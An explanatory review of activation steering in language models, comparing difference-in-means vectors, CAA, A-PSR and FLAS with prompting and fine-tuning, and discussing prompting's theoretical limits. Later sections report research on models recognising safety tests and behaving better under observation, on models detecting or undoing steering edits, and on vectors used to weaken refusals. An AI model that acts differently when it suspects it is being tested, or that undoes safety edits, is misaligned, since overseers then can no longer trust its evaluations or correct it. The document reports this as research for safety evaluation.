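Suppose the vacuuming robot plans its day with a language model, and its maker wants more cautious plans. An engineer writes one set of prompts that express caution and another that express carelessness, keeping them otherwise as similar as possible. The engineer runs the model on every prompt and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each cautious prompt gives a vector b, and each careless prompt gives a vector a. The steering vector, as Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation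 Steering*, write it, is

v = (b₁ + … + b_n) / n − (a₁ + … + a_m) / m

where n and m are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. This is the mean of one set minus the mean of the other, which gives the method its name, *difference-in-means*. Anything the two sets share, such as English grammar and the subject of cleaning, should mostly cancel out.

From then on, whenever the model writes a plan, a program adds the vector to the activations x at the same layer:

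x ← x + αv

The later layers continue their calculation from the altered numbers. The engineer chooses the strength α and the layer by trying several of each on test prompts. A negative α pushes the model towards carelessness, and an α of zero restores the original model.

A layer with only two numbers can illustrate what α does. Suppose the two cautious prompts give (4, 3) and (6, 1), with a mean of (5, 2), and the two careless prompts give (1, 0) and (3, 2), with a mean of (2, 1). Then v = (3, 1). Suppose also that the later layers produce a cautious plan when the first number is above 3, and readable text when the second is between 0 and 4. Without steering, the robot's current activation is (1, 2).

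| α | New activation | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | careless, readable |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | careless, readable |
| 1 | (4, 3) | cautious, readable |
| 2 | (7, 4) | cautious, barely readable |
| 4 | (13, 6) | unreadable |

The text breaks down because v also contains a 1 in its second place. That number has nothing to do with caution and got into the vector because the cautious examples happened to differ from the careless ones in some other way, such as sentence length. The first number also causes trouble because at α = 4 it reaches 13, more than twice the highest value in the examples, and the later layers of a real network would not have been trained on such inputs. Real models have no sharp limits like these, but a large enough α damages their text too.

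### From one pair of words to many examples

Researchers had already moved image generators along a direction that produced smiles. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text generation, using only one pair of prompts. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gave a vector that made a model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

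A single pair of words can differ in many ways besides the intended one. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) therefore averaged the differences over many pairs, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). An, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* that averaging gives a more stable direction. CAA uses questions with two possible answers, marked (A) and (B). Rimsky and colleagues run the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and subtract one run's activations at the answer letter from the other's. They also shuffle which answer gets which letter, because otherwise the vector might only represent the difference between "A" and "B".

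Steering looked better than prompting in early results, but prompting is much harder to beat in newer models because they are trained to follow instructions. Turner and colleagues tried to make OPT, a model without that training, less toxic. A prompt raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while a vector lowered it to 0.112.

### Why one vector should work everywhere

The program adds the same vector v to every activation, whatever the text is about. This makes sense only if the network represents a concept as a direction, so that the same direction means "more cautious" in a plan for the kitchen and in a plan for the nursery. Researchers call this assumption the *linear representation hypothesis*. Earlier studies give it some support, having found such directions for truthfulness, sentiment and the refusal of requests.

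The assumption can fail even when the examples are good. Abdullaev and colleagues describe a case where the wanted behaviour forms two separate clusters. Suppose the robot can be cautious by asking permission, with activations near (3, 4), or by stopping, with activations near (3, −4), while careless plans lie near (0, 0). The two clusters average to (3, 0), so v = (3, 0). Steering moves a careless plan to a point between the clusters, where the model neither asks nor stops. No value of α fixes this, because changing α only moves the plan along the line that runs between the clusters.

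Their alternative calculates a new push for each activation, towards nearby examples of the wanted behaviour and away from nearby examples of the unwanted one. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids a fixed vector. It adapts a model to a user's preferences by storing a separate pair of vectors for each past exchange and combining those most relevant to the new question. Both methods are more flexible than a single v, but they need access to stored examples or vectors while the model runs.

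### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested steering on a few behaviours at a time. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two of Google's small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. The methods that needed training data had 144 examples for each concept. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

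A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how relevant it was to the user's instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with full marks for relevance and fluency but only 1 for the concept gets 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in irrelevant or incoherent answers.

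Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894 across four combinations of model and layer, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means. In every steering method, increasing α made the answers less relevant. It also brought in more of the concept at the later layers, but at the earlier layers the concept score eventually fell too.

*AxBench* also tested how well each method could detect a concept in existing text. Difference-in-means scored highest, at 0.942 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Vectors from linear probes did almost as well, at 0.940, but scored only 0.098 at steering. A direction can therefore detect a concept very well and still be of little use for producing it. *RoboIRS* found a similar problem with robots, where a vector that predicted failure did not necessarily point towards success.

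Vectors from sparse autoencoders, the networks that supply the features for dictionary-based steering, did worst relative to their reputation, averaging 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels caused much of this, because a language model had guessed what each feature meant. When they matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, they got results close to those of LoRA, the compact form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. They point out that prompting has an advantage here because developers trained these models to follow prompts.

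Two methods from May 2026 beat prompting on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes A-PSR, a trained system whose vectors imitate the effect of a prompt. A-PSR edits every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAS, which uses a trained network to move the activations based on a description of the concept. The scores below are for edits at layer 20, except for A-PSR and the methods that don't edit a particular layer.

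| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

FLAS also works on concepts that were not in its training data. On these it scored 1.015 with the smaller model and 1.113 with the larger one, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. The lead over prompting almost disappears with the larger model, which follows prompts much better. Both Gemma models date from 2024, so the comparison might differ on a current model.

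A-PSR and FLAS keep the model's own weights frozen, but both need training, unlike the simple subtraction that made steering attractive. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) improves the subtraction without training. Its method starts from the difference between the mean for the wanted concept and the mean for all concepts, then removes the directions in which the other concepts vary more than the wanted one does. In the two-number example, this would ideally turn (3, 1) into (3, 0).

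To test this, they skewed the data by taking about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The unfiltered vector then pointed largely towards that topic, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector stayed nearly perpendicular to the topic and scored 0.543. On their full version of the *AxBench* test, the method scored 0.84 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48 for ordinary CAA and 1.03 for prompting.

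With the same model, however, the filtered vectors did better than prompting on other kinds of behaviour. They scored 89.4 out of 100 for expressing emotions, compared with 76.7 for prompting, and 82.4 for personality traits, compared with 70.4. The prompts were short instructions, whereas the researchers tuned the vectors separately for each concept, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap. But a vector is plausibly better suited to setting the tone of a whole answer than to making the answer mention a bridge.

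Developers can also combine prompting with steering. Heyman and Vandeputte tested models on instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. Mistral-7B followed 61.8% of them with a prompt alone and 85.5% with a prompt plus a single-layer version of PSR, but the coherence of its answers fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

### What else the vector changes

The *AxBench* score covers relevance and fluency but not arithmetic, general knowledge or safety. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of all three and compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Methods that learn their edit from examples generally had a better trade-off than simple subtraction.

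The table below shows some of their results for Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns show changes on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained when the researchers took methods they had made or trained in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
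|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, but it reduced relevance more than four times as much as prompting did. Difference-in-means was worse than prompting in every column. In other languages, most methods introduced the concept about as strongly as in English, but the answers were less relevant and less fluent. If the robot's maker tested a vector only on English requests, a family that speaks Korean might get cautious plans that don't answer the question.

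Subtraction has the advantage of needing little data. The full effect of difference-in-means is small, but it got a large part of that effect from only a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS and LoRA needed many more.

A weak vector sometimes improved abilities that it wasn't supposed to affect. This improvement disappeared or became a decline when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, so it wasn't just a general effect of disturbing the network slightly. They think it happens because the network's representations of different concepts overlap. If so, side effects can come from this overlap as well as from damage done by too strong a vector, and a smaller α won't always remove them.

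The same overlap matters for safety. Studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues found that steering towards one concept can change how biased a model is, how often it refuses requests and how easily users can get around its safety training. Researchers have used vectors both to weaken refusal and to make models refuse more selectively and resist manipulation better. A vector chosen for a harmless purpose, such as a friendlier tone, could therefore also affect refusals. Safety tests of the unsteered model would not detect this, so the developer would need to repeat them with the vector switched on.

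### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can hide the fact that a vector has the opposite effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured CAA separately on each question in 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. They used the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two answers:

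m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the values of m. If m rises from −2 to 0 to 2 as the strength goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the slope is 2 and steering works as intended on that question. If the slope is negative, steering makes the behaviour less likely. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions.

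Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. In one set, for example, steering worked better when the wanted answer was labelled B, and in another when it was labelled A. The researchers had already balanced the letters in the data used to make the vectors, so more careful shuffling would not have solved the problem. For many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

The sets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B too. Vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering carried over best between prompts where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because developers mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

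Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied what predicts whether steering works, using Llama-2-7B and 36 sets of questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. They tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to create the vector, and none was clearly best. Vectors made from the same questions with different kinds of prompt often pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

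Two measurements did predict success. One is how well the individual differences agree in direction. Suppose one pair of examples gives a difference of (4, 1) and another gives (−2, 1). Their mean is (1, 1). For inputs like the second pair, the behaviour lies in the direction (−2, 1), and the dot product of the mean with that direction is (1 × −2) + (1 × 1) = −1. Because this is negative, adding the mean pushes these inputs slightly away from the behaviour. This would not happen if the two differences were (4, 1) and (3, 1).

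The other measurement is how cleanly the vector separates the positive and negative examples. Braun and colleagues placed every activation on the line between the two means. The two sets of examples formed tight, separate groups when the behaviour was easy to steer, and overlapped when it was hard to steer.

Before using a vector, an engineer can check both with the activations used to make it. If the robot's cautious and careless examples overlap, the engineer knows early to try something else. But these measurements predict only how well steering will work across a whole set of questions, not which individual inputs will move the wrong way. The experiments used one model from 2023 and multiple-choice answers, so the exact rates may not apply to longer text from newer models.

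### A test with fixed settings

Researchers often choose the best α for each test, but a deployed product would normally run with one setting for everything. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose the strength once for each method and kept it fixed. They then applied three requirements to the steered model:

- On ordinary questions, it must give the wanted answer an average probability of at least 0.70, which must be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Its accuracy must also rise by at least 0.05 and vary little between questions.
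- Its accuracy on general tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning may fall by no more than 0.02.
- It must keep at least 80% of that average probability under the hardest of several changes to the prompt.

The changes include giving the model a role, labelling the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and writing the question in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits.

Ding and colleagues report combined results for steering four models towards refusal with two methods, CAA and ITI. ITI takes its vector from a linear classifier. None of the eight combinations of model and method met the first requirement. CAA met the second on all four models, while ITI met it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B met the third.

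The probabilities for CAA show where the verdicts come from. Base64 was the hardest change for all four models.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

All the Base64 results are close to 0.5, which is what a model would get by guessing between two answers. These models are small and old and may have been unable to read the question, in which case the test shows little about steering. Gemma-7B's pass is also less impressive than it looks, because its steered probability was only 0.58 and could fall little before reaching 0.5. CAA on Llama-2-7B failed mainly because its steered probability started higher and had further to fall.

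The milder changes are a fairer test, and their results were mixed. When steering Llama-2-7B on questions about hallucination, CAA raised the probability of the wanted answer from 0.59 to 0.78. That probability fell to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model a role and to 0.72 when the answers were renumbered. But on questions about refusal, giving Llama-2-13B a role raised the probability from 0.75 to 0.86. A developer could not have predicted from the ordinary questions whether a new prompt would raise or lower the probability.

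The loss of general ability depended mostly on the method. On Llama-2-7B, CAA changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point on any of the four general tests. ITI lowered reading comprehension by about 10 points. A method based on principal components, which finds the direction of greatest variation in the data, lowered reading comprehension by 20 points and general knowledge by 14. It also steered the model the wrong way on hallucination questions, reducing the probability of the wanted answer from 0.59 to 0.36.

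The robot's maker would have to repeat such tests over time as well as across prompts. Xenos and colleagues report an encouraging result from steering a model through 20-turn conversations. With their filtered vector, the model kept expressing the concept fluently and eventually did as well as with a system prompt, while with other steering methods it drifted. A program adds the vector again at every token, so a growing log of old messages doesn't weaken its effect the way it can weaken the effect of a sentence in the context.

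### Whether a model can detect or undo the edit

The layers after an edit can partly cancel it without anything resembling awareness. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between a steered model's activations and those of the same model prompted for flattery. They divided this by the distance between the prompted and ordinary models, so a value of 1 means the steered model is as far from the prompted one as the ordinary model is. When they added a vector at a single layer, the value rose above 1 at that layer, meaning the edit had moved the activations further from the prompted state, then fell below 1 in the later layers. They think the network can partly return to its usual behaviour after an unnatural edit.

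*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, tested whether models can also report an edit. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some runs, Lindsey then added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters. At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 runs without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

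The model often reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it can't have worked this out by reading its own answer. Weak vectors went undetected, and very strong ones produced garbled text or answers that were all about the concept. Even at the best strength, the model reported only about one in five injections, although the question had told it what to look for. It would probably report fewer in ordinary use. But the most capable models in the experiment did best, so the models of late 2026 may report more.

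A model can also correct its answer while the vector is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which vectors pushed models off the subject of a question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off partway through, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on the right subject. Smaller models did this less often. Prompting the model to monitor itself made such corrections more common.

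This kind of correction is useful if the vector is a mistake or an attack. It would be a problem if the developer relies on the vector for safety, since a capable model might treat the added caution as an error and write its usual plan anyway. However, the experiments used vectors unrelated to the question, and a model may be less likely to start again when the vector fits the task.

### Steering as a way to test a model

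Developers also use steering to study their own models before release. One reason is that a model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested. This could partly explain why newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated hacking exercises. If researchers can suppress the model's representation of being tested, they can see whether it still behaves well.

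Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in the model's system card (2025), the report on testing and safety that the company publishes with a new model. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during tests that the situation looked artificial. Researchers found directions in its activations that represented this suspicion, suppressed them and reran the behaviour tests. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some of these runs, but generally remained no more common than in earlier Claude models. The suspicion of being tested therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the model's good behaviour in tests.

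A prompt would be a poor substitute here, because telling a model that it is not in a test could easily make it more suspicious, whereas a vector can reduce the suspicion without mentioning tests. But the result depends on how completely the vector removes the suspicion, and a model that stops writing about tests may still represent them in some other way. The vector may also change behaviour for unrelated reasons. Comparing it with random vectors of the same size helps to rule out general damage, but the direction for "this is a test" could still overlap with, for example, the one for caution.

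Researchers who use steering this way can average over many runs and discard those in which the text broke down, so an occasional input on which the vector shifts behaviour the wrong way has little effect on their conclusion. In the family's robot, the same vector would have to work on a single occasion, the afternoon when the baby is asleep.

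## Whether prompting and activation steering do the same thing

A prompt and a steering vector both change a model's activations without changing its weights. Prompting might therefore be an indirect form of steering, in which case an engineer could replace one with the other.

### Measuring what a prompt adds

In *Steer Like the LLM*, the paper that introduced A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as a steering intervention and measure it. They told a model to flatter the user and let it write an answer. Then they ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token i:

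Δ_i = A_i(with the instruction) − A_i(without it)

An ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token, but Δ_i was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It was consistently larger at sentence markers and at branching points, where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. For example, an answer that has reached "I" could continue with "completely agree" or "see it differently", so the instruction matters much more there than halfway through a long word.

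The effect also varied across layers. Some layers added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large contribution or the layer after it.

Heyman and Vandeputte then built replacements for prompts, called PSR models, which calculate a strength for each token:

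A′ = A + α λ(A) z, where λ(A) = max(0, A · w + b)

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and λ(A) is the strength for one token, which depends on its activations A. If b is −2, a token with A · w = 3 gets a strength of 1, while a token with A · w = 1 gets a strength of zero, so its activations don't change. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones, or until the prompted answers become more probable. The training data included only answers in which the prompt had worked, so steering could outperform the prompt it replaces.

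The table shows how strongly three models expressed unwanted traits (evil, flattery and making things up) on a scale from 0 to 100. Each steering method's score comes from answers about as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
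| The same with token-specific strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| The same with token-specific strength (A-PSR) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helped all three models when the edit was in one layer, but made little difference when it was in every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a steering edit of constant strength to the right tokens. Steering can therefore get much the same result as a prompt without copying how the prompt's effect varies across tokens.

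On the *AxBench* concepts, A-PSR beat prompting. On instructions about format, the better version of A-PSR scored from about 2 percentage points above prompting to 14 below it. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single direction cannot represent both "two" and "three". With those instructions excluded, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

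Heyman and Vandeputte also compared activations directly, for flattery in Llama-3.2-3B. From layer 10 onwards, replacing the flattery prompt with A-PSR's vectors changed the activations less than rewording the prompt did.

### Steering only one token

A system prompt appears once, at the start, while steering usually adds a vector at every token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied existing steering methods only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and a few after it. Across four models and five tasks, steering a single token often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general abilities. It could even affect the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning.

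This can work because later tokens attend to the edited token much as they would to a prompt. The text the model has already written also helps sustain the changed behaviour. Zhu and Zhu prove that, in one attention layer with the other activations held fixed, changing an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. A single change can match the prompt's effect on a whole family of later tokens. For tokens outside that family, the error grows with their distance from it. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. The proof does not extend to a whole network.

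However, a vector added only once may fade over a long conversation, as a prompt can.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of starting point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) offers a formula that covers both prompting and activation steering. The researchers asked models whether they would make certain statements, such as one typical of a narcissist. Before the question, they placed up to 128 example questions with narcissistic answers in the context. They also added a steering vector to the models' activations and varied its strength.

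If p is the probability of the narcissistic answer, its log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at 50%. The formula is

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^k

where b is the starting value, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and k are constants. In Bayesian terms, b is the model's prior and the examples are evidence. Steering adds the same amount regardless of the question, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change to the prior.

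Suppose the prior is −4, each example adds 0.5 and steering adds 2. This is a simplified version with k = 1.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 12 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Four examples with steering have the same effect as eight without it. The table also shows why behaviour can change suddenly. Without steering, the first four examples raise the probability by 10 percentage points and the next four raise it by 38, although both groups add the same amount to the log-odds.

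In real models k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. If k were 0.5 and eight examples still added 4 in total, the steered model would need only two examples to reach 50%. Steering can therefore replace more examples than it would if k were 1.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's answers at some steering strengths and used it to predict the answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personalities. The correlation for the number of examples at which the model switched to the new personality was 0.97, and in two other small models it was 0.97 and 0.91. The formula also worked for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personality after only a few examples.

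These predictions are very good, but only for personalities that the researchers had already measured. A new personality would require collecting data and fitting the constants again. The predictions could also still be off by several examples despite the high correlation. The formula fails when steering is very strong, because the answers then approach 50% whatever the context contains. Steering had no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini.

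The formula implies that developers can miss a large change if they run only a short test. In the worked example, a tester who gives the model no examples sees the unwanted behaviour rise from 2% to 12%, but does not see that a user now needs only half as many examples to make the behaviour more likely than not.

### A prompt written as a change of weights

The formula describes behaviour without explaining what happens inside the network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the calculation itself. When a model processes a token, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes on a list of numbers. The next layer multiplies this list by a weight matrix W. Let the list be a without the prompt and a + δ with it. They look for a change ΔW that would give the same result with no prompt:

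(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), so ΔW a = Wδ

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖² satisfies this, because aᵀa = ‖a‖²

This ΔW is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so every row of the matrix is a multiple of the same row. Such a matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. Dherin and colleagues prove that, of all the changes that work, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries.

For example, suppose W leaves every list unchanged, a is (2, 0) and the prompt adds δ = (0, 1). The formula gives a ΔW that adds half of the first number to the second. Without the prompt, the altered weights turn (2, 0) into (2, 1), which is what the original weights produce with the prompt.

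A model doesn't calculate ΔW or change its stored weights when it reads a prompt, but its output matches that of a network with different weights and no prompt. The phrase "without changing the weights" therefore describes what the system stores and doesn't tell us how much the computation has changed. Injection and fine-tuning still differ in practice, because deleting the prompt removes its effect, whereas a fine-tuned change carries over into every later conversation.

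Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output. Including this step gives the formula a second part, a vector that resembles a steering vector. The matrix part resembles the edits researchers make to a model's weights to change a single fact. Dherin and colleagues therefore see prompts, steering vectors and weight edits as related forms of one mechanism.

The result requires only that a is not zero and that the next layer begins with a matrix multiplication. It holds for a prompt of random words and for an untrained network, so it can't explain why good examples help a model when nonsense doesn't.

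ΔW also depends on the token. If another token has a = (1, 1), the ΔW from the example turns it into (1, 1.5), but the prompt might have had a different effect on that token. An exact match generally needs a new ΔW for each token, whereas fine-tuning makes the same change for every token. This may be partly why models use facts in their context differently from facts trained into their weights, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

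Dherin and colleagues looked for a single ΔW that could approximately replace a context for any question. It became more accurate as they calculated it from more sample questions, up to 100, and it also worked on new questions. But the network had only one layer and could do only linear regression, predicting a number from a weighted sum of others. They also checked the exact formula in a ten-layer network on the same kind of task, and the results agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the derivation to every position in the text and to later layers in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and also tested it on linear regression.

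### Limits on what a prompt can do

A prompt can't do everything that fine-tuning can, even if it is equivalent to a change of weights. Petrov, Torr and Bibi show why in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). They study prefixes, which are trained vectors that take the place of a prompt at every layer. Any ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

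In an attention layer, each token divides its attention among the tokens it can read. Suppose one token gives 60% of its attention to "nursery", 30% to "dirty" and 10% to the rest. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%. "Nursery" still gets twice as much as "dirty", and no prefix can change that ratio within the layer. If a one-vector prefix takes a share q of the attention, the layer's output is

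new output = (1 − q) × old output + q × v

where v is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix but not on the rest of the text. The prefix therefore works much like a steering vector whose strength q varies between tokens, which fits Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small networks:

- A network that had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix scored 0%. The network's attention went to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse this.
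- Another network had learned four tasks: sorting in either order, adding one to each digit and adding two. It had no indication of which task to do and chose more or less at random. A prefix made it do the right one at least 90% of the time.
- In a deeper network with the same four skills, a prefix combined sorting with adding one and scored 93%. On an unfamiliar task, counting how often each digit occurred, it scored 1%.

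LoRA, which changes the weights, scored 92% on the counting task in a four-layer network, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%. Prompts seem able to select and combine skills a model already has, but not to add new ones. This limit applies more to skills than to facts. For example, the nursery rule is new to the robot, but the robot only needs to be able to read a rule and tell the time to follow it.

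*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian theory to reach a similar conclusion, that prompting has limits only changes to the weights can overcome. In the log-odds formula, for example, if training left a possibility with a probability of zero, its log-odds are minus infinity, and no number of examples can raise them.

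Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used toy problems, and that a prefix in one layer can change attention in the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes do change attention considerably in large language models but still perform poorly. They attribute this to the share q. A long prefix takes so much attention that the model partly ignores the question, while a long question leaves little attention for the prefix. Their method moves the trained part so that it no longer competes with the question for attention, and it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six tests with little training data.

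A steering vector doesn't compete for attention either, which probably helps explain why a growing log of messages can weaken a sentence in the context more than it weakens a vector added at every token.

Other proofs seem to contradict these limits. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarises a proof that the right prefixes can make a frozen transformer approximate any continuous function. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a wide class of functions.

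In Hsu and Lai's proof, however, the prompt is a set of calculated vectors that serves as a table of stored values, and the network averages the entries closest to the question. Each function needs its own table, and the vectors don't have to correspond to any words. The fixed weights can also limit what a prompt can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives examples of small datasets that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn from such vectors, under certain assumptions about the network.

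Prompts made of real words are more limited still. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every possible task with a text prompt of manageable length. Prompts much shorter than the task usually add little. With prompts much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to every question that has the same length and last token. The paper also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though people often find good prompts by trial and error.

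### States that no prompt can produce

A vector can take any value, while a prompt has to consist of tokens from a fixed list. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different continuations. When they replaced the token with a vector they could adjust freely, they found 46,812 different continuations, and there were more to find.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can. A model can read only a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each one leads to a single point in activation space. To match a prompt, a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points, which has probability zero. Even if the steering vector were chosen to hit such a point, the match would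 almost surely fail at the next token. In tests on three language models, two search methods found no matching prompt.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that if an engineer can break a model's safety training by steering, it doesn't follow that a user could do the same with a prompt. But their proof covers only exact matches between activations. Two wordings of the same instruction also produce different activations, yet they may have the same effect on the answer. The proof leaves open the more important question of whether some prompt comes close enough to cause the same behaviour. A-PSR's closeness to a real prompt suggests that such prompts do exist for some steered states.

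The same question applies to Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The results show how the model behaves in ordinary use only if ordinary conversations produce activations similar to those in the steered model.

### Practical differences

Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, but steering requires access to the model's activations. If a company keeps its model closed, its customers can't steer the model unless the company offers steering as a service.

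A prompt is also easier to inspect. A colleague can read the nursery rule and notice that the hours are wrong, whereas a steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers with a label that may be inaccurate. But reading a prompt isn't enough to predict its effect, as the changes to Grok's prompt showed.

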